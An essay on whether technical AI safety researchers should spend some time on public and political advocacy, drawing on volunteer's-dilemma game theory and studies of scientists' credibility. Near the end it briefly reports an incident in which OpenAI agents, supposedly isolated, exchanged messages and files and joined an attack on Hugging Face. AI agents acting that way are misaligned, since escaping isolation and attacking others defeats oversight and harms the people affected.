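In game theory, the person best suited to a task can, oddly, be the least likely to do it. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) describes three people watching someone drown, only one of whom can swim. In the equilibrium where all three choose at random, the swimmer is the least likely to jump in, because each person's chance of jumping has to leave the others indifferent between jumping and waiting. Non-swimmers have a lot to lose by jumping, so they will take the risk only if they doubt that the swimmer will.

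Real people act more sensibly than the theory predicts, at least in pairs. Diekmann tested it on 328 students in Mannheim, who played for money. In one version the benefit was 100 points, and acting cost one player 10 points and the other 50. The theory predicted that the low-cost player would act 50 per cent of the time and the high-cost player 90 per cent. Instead, 95 per cent of the low-cost players acted and only 19 per cent of the high-cost ones did. Apparently both players saw that the one with the lower cost was the obvious person to act.

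But in groups of five, where one player had a cost of 40 and the others 50, only 30 per cent of the lower-cost players acted, compared with 56 per cent of the rest. AI safety is more like these larger groups, because the differences between people are often small, nobody can look up how everyone compares, and people are poor judges of their own ability. Waiting for the best-suited person to act works only if that person knows they are the best suited.

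The theory is also too pessimistic about large groups, because some people like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to every member of a group except one, and asked who would give up a little so that the remaining member got most of $10 too. Only the first volunteer had to pay. When helping cost $1 and was anonymous, 22 per cent of people volunteered at the first possible moment, although waiting might have saved them the dollar. At that rate, a group of thirty would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of containing at least one such person. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) showed that, in theory, large groups can also be sure of a volunteer if people dislike not knowing the odds.

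Bergstrom and colleagues found that the share of eager volunteers rose to 36 per cent when the experimenters announced who had paid, so a wish for status can lead people to do useful work. They thought, though, that eager volunteers would not be enough for a job that needs many people. Someone will always write the first letter about AI to a parliament, but contacting every member's office takes many more people, including some who would rather not do it.

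Unlike the players in the basic game, people in AI safety can talk to each other. When people can see what others are doing, each has to decide how long to wait before volunteering. Weesie (1994) analysed this problem in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*. One way to shorten the wait is to offer to do a job by a certain date unless someone better comes forward. A volunteer in Tasmania did something similar after writing a single letter to their member of parliament, who offered a meeting. The volunteer asked someone more experienced to go in their place.

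## Should technical researchers advocate as well as research?

A researcher can write a letter to a member of parliament without changing careers. Although people usually compare research and advocacy as full-time jobs, someone can do mostly one and a little of the other, and several of the best-known advocates for AI safety have done roughly that.

### What the famous scientists did

Some people in the field claim that technical people have done most of the effective public advocacy so far, citing Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Dan Hendrycks and Ian Hogarth. Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hendrycks devised a widely used test of language models and runs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Hogarth is a weaker example because, although he studied machine learning, he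 made his name as an entrepreneur and investor. In April 2023 he published a long newspaper essay against the race to build "God-like AI", and two months later the British government put him in charge of its new AI taskforce.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He was 75 and said it was time to retire anyway, so he gave up less than a younger researcher would have. Bengio gave up more working time. He testified to the US Senate and chaired the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review by about a hundred experts, backed by 30 countries. He also lost some goodwill at Mila, the research institute he founded in Montreal. In an interview quoted by the LessWrong user 307th, Bengio recalled that most of the colleagues who reacted feared that talk of "science-fiction-sounding risks" would draw attention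 away from discrimination and other present harms. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, so he now does both research and advocacy.

The effects of this advocacy are harder to judge. The international report clearly resulted from Bengio's work. The extinction statement, which Hinton and Bengio signed first, got a lot of press coverage, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that it raised public interest. Both men also supported Scott Wiener's AI safety bill in California, which the governor vetoed.

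The claim about technical people is probably right about publicity, since a Nobel laureate's warning makes the news. It is much less certain for legislation, which involves work that doesn't make the news, such as a lobbyist's repeated meetings about whistleblower law.

Hinton and Bengio are also poor role models for most safety researchers, since they became famous by making AI more capable. 307th thought the field had overlooked this. The field discourages worried people from publishing research that advances AI, yet such research is why officials listen to Bengio and to Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. If worried students avoid it, fewer of the next generation's eminent professors will be worried. But a reputation like Bengio's or Russell's takes decades to build, as 307th conceded, and the research speeds up AI in the meantime. This route is therefore a bad choice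 for anyone who expects dangerous systems within a few years.

### A few weeks a year

A scientist's reputation is most useful early in discussions with officials. An official who hears from a campaigner has to work out whether the danger is real, and may have neither the time nor the training to do it. A respected computer scientist can settle much of that question in one meeting. Later, when everyone knows what the scientist thinks, passing a bill takes someone who can work out which legislators will vote for it.

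Ann, the best researcher of the four invented people, can produce 10 units of research in a year or 5 of advocacy. Suppose that a unit of either is worth the same, and that her advocacy grows with the square root of the time she gives it, so that the first hours achieve the most. If she spends a fraction t of the year on advocacy, her total is

10(1 − t) + 5√t.

The total is highest when √t is 1/4, so t is 1/16, or a little over three weeks a year. Ann then gives up 0.625 units of research and gains 1.25 of advocacy. Eve, the professional campaigner, produces a steady 8 units of advocacy a year, so in the same three weeks she would produce 0.5, and Ann produces two and a half times as much. Over a full year, though, Eve is the better advocate, and Ann would halve her own output by changing careers.

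How much time a researcher should spend on advocacy depends heavily on their reputation. A beginner who is as productive as Ann in research, but whose full year of advocacy would be worth only 1 unit, should spend 1/400 of the year on advocacy. That is five hours of a 2,000-hour working year, enough to sign a letter and write to a representative.

Preparation can use up most of the gain. If Ann needs 100 hours of media training and reading about Congress before she can advocate effectively, she gives up another 0.5 units of research in the first year, and her net gain falls from 0.625 to 0.125. She is therefore better off repeating one kind of advocacy, such as briefing officials on her own subject, than trying a new kind each year.

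### Does advocacy cost scientists trust?

Ann's three weeks are worth having only if people still believe her after she has taken a side. Many scientists doubt that people would. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear that colleagues will question one's objectivity. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, found that in most countries most people want scientists to engage more in society and policymaking. But they may react differently when an individual scientist demands a specific law.

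In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography of an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. They wrote versions with six levels of advocacy, from a plain report that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million to a call for a specific policy. According to one of the researchers, writing in The Conversation, participants found Wilson as credible when he called for action on climate change or lower emissions from coal plants as when he just described the evidence. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and Eos reported that the drop was slight. Trust in scientists as a group did not noticeably change.

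The 2017 study tested mild advocacy. Participants never saw the interview, and they rated every version of the post as more scientific than political. Wilson was also an older white man, and the researchers thought the public might be less tolerant of a woman or a nonwhite scientist.

The nuclear result suggests that a scientist's credibility depends more on which policy they support than on whether they advocate at all. *Controversy matters* tested this on four subjects. Scientists who supported uncontroversial policies never lost credibility and sometimes gained it. Those who supported controversial policies lost credibility on flu, gained it on severe weather, and neither lost nor gained it on climate change or marijuana.

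Scientists may lose little credibility even if they break the law in a protest. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, had 2,856 Americans read about a climate protest that was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, in others he joined it, and in the rest only ordinary citizens took part. The scientist lost no credibility by joining, and neither did environmental scientists in general. But his involvement didn't make readers any more supportive of the activists or any less supportive of oil and gas drilling.

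Ann's advantage over Eve in persuading the public depends on people giving extra weight to a scientist, and in this experiment they gave the scientist none. But he was a stranger who appeared in a short text, so the result may not apply to someone as well known as Hinton. An official with technical questions may also value expertise more than a newspaper reader does, so Ann's time is probably better spent on briefings than on marches.

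Endorsing a politician, however, can reduce trust among the opponent's supporters. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested the effect the following summer on 4,260 Americans. Half read about the endorsement and half about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, a very large effect for a short message. When offered articles about vaccines and new Covid variants, about 23 per cent of the Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with 37 per cent of those who had read about the design.

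Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Biden supporters trusted *Nature* only slightly more than before, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anybody's opinion of the candidates. He measured reactions only once, so they may have faded. An endorsement by an individual scientist might also do less harm, because *Nature* is so prominent.

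Zhang attributed the contrast with Kotcher's result to the degree of advocacy, because telling people how to vote goes further than recommending a policy. But the scientist in the protest experiment went just as far and lost nothing. Party politics looks like a better explanation. If so, supporting a bill, and perhaps even joining a march, is much less risky for a researcher than endorsing a candidate.

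### Do the results apply to AI experts?

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI experts. The nearest study is a survey of Americans, *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025). It suggests that the public mostly thinks AI scientists know their subject but is less sure that they are honest. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence in 2025, compared with 3.91 for scientists in general, and 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56.

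An AI researcher therefore starts with less trust than Dr Wilson did. She may have less to lose by advocating, or her advocacy may confirm people's suspicions; the survey does not show which. Respondents may have been thinking of the people who build AI for companies, and a researcher who warns against those companies could make a better impression. *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (Washington AI Network, 2026) describes a June 2026 poll in which 54 per cent of Americans had a lot or some trust in independent scientists to make decisions about AI, compared with 36 per cent for Congress.

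AI scientists do have an advantage because their subject is not yet partisan. Liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with a gap of 1.32 points for climate scientists. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025 also found that AI was not a polarised issue. Zhang's experiment suggests that prominent AI scientists could lose this advantage by backing one party. They might alienate the other party's voters and gain almost nothing from their own side.

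### The other costs

Advocacy may damage researchers' relations with AI companies. Many researchers believe they need a company's newest models to do relevant work, though some company employees said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that they had little more access than academics. Annoying a company does little harm to a researcher who studies openly available models, but more to one whose project depends on the company's permission.

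Employees face more direct limits. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. Another former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

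Employees who left AI companies were not always free to speak. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the story came out, OpenAI dropped the demand and let him keep the shares. California's SB-53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it does not give anyone a right to criticise an employer at a rally. Many employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names.

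Advocates also have to simplify, which Robert Miles feared would distort their thinking. A researcher's public position can start to influence her research. Transformer quotes a paper's warning that worried researchers may be too quick to see "rogue" behaviour in AI systems, because they belong to a close community that already expects it. Someone who has spent three weeks telling legislators that models deceive their makers will find it harder to publish a result showing that one did not. She can reduce this risk by writing down in advance what result would change her mind, and by letting a sceptic check her work.

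### Are researchers with company ties compromised?

Holly Elmore, who now runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the greater danger comes from the companies. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, announced he was joining Anthropic. He explained at length that he thought the technology had a significant probability of "destroying the entire future of the human species". Elmore called him a "sellout" and his explanation "grade A cope". The following month she defended this kind of criticism in an interview with *Foom*, a magazine about AI safety research. She shared the interview in *Read "The moral critic of the AI industry"*.

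Elmore argues that people in AI safety reject a pause largely because they would lose their access to the companies and their reputation there if they supported one. They trained for technical safety work, and their friends admire it. She thinks those who join a company hoping to change it soon adopt its view and help one another justify staying. She expects meaningful technical safety work only after a pause.

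Some evidence supports the closeness Elmore describes. According to Transformer, almost every AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. A founder and several researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests the companies' models, used to work for such companies. Transformer's sources thought that people generally handled these ties in good faith. But that doesn't rule out Elmore's explanation, which is about how sincere people come to believe what suits them.

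Her argument gives a reason to examine insiders' opinions closely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Someone with no ties to any company might also conclude that a pause would fail. Her manner also has drawbacks. In Shapira's podcast episode *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she accused Eliezer Yudkowsky, Zvi and the host himself of selling out, and the host asked whether she was alienating allies for little benefit. Researchers who might give a campaign three weeks a year are less likely to offer them to someone who calls their colleagues sellouts. But people disillusioned with the companies may be glad to hear someone say it.

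The main reply to this kind of criticism is that insiders made the danger believable. 307th made this argument to fellow pause campaigners, who had accused the heads of AI companies of making campaigning harder. 307th argued that if Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had stayed out of AI, companies such as Meta and Nvidia would have led the field, and their leaders would have dismissed the risk as science fiction. 307th concluded that the three had done more than almost anyone to make a halt possible, even though none of them wanted one.

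The events of 2026 fit this argument fairly well, since a call for a slower pace from the heads of AI companies got attention that campaigners had not. But the argument leaves out some of the harm these men may have done. If they also brought dangerous AI several years closer, campaigners got more credible warnings but less time to use them. 307th considered an acceleration of one to five years and still thought the companies did more good than harm, but this is a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

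The reply is also weaker as a defence of someone who joins a company today. The public has already heard the warning from the people at the top, so one more worried employee adds little credibility, and the company may not let that employee speak. Such a person has to justify the job by the research it makes possible. In the June 2026 poll, only 13 per cent of Americans had a lot of trust in the heads of AI companies to make decisions about AI, and 34 per cent had none. That distrust might extend to their staff, since *Public perception of scientists* notes that people may think privately funded scientists work more for profit than for the public good. Hinton avoided much of this problem by leaving Google before he spoke out. He kept what he had learned there, and nobody could say that Google was paying him to give the warning.

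### What each group can give the other

Most researchers will never be famous, but their findings can still help campaigners. The polling firm Engagious (2026) tested messages about AI on focus groups in two rounds. In the first, an argument that invoked Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Between the rounds, the full story of the attack on Hugging Face came out, and the firm replaced the references to the three men with a simple account of what OpenAI's agents had done. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in the first round now seemed real.

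The firm called the effect sizable, but the incident may not explain all of it, because the firm rewrote the messages between rounds and talked to different people. Still, the account of the incident could be specific partly because technical people had investigated it. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Campaigners could use these findings without the investigators having to attend a protest or endorse a bill.

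Campaigners can also reduce how much research a researcher gives up to do a few weeks of advocacy. Suppose Eve spends 20 hours arranging Ann's meetings and telling her what each official cares about, and this cuts Ann's preparation from 100 hours to 10. Eve gives up 0.08 units of advocacy, and Ann saves 0.45 units of research.

Campaigners also make it more likely that someone will use researchers' results. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland reported that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in most spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. They called publicly for a ban, and the industry attacked their work for years. Environmental groups took up the cause, and the United States banned most of these sprays in 1978. Diplomats were already negotiating when British scientists found the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the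 gases.

AI safety has a smaller example in the outside evaluators that companies promised to admit in September 2026. Employees and campaigners helped create the pressure for that promise, but only people with technical training can do the evaluations. If Congress made these evaluations compulsory, the field would need many more evaluators.
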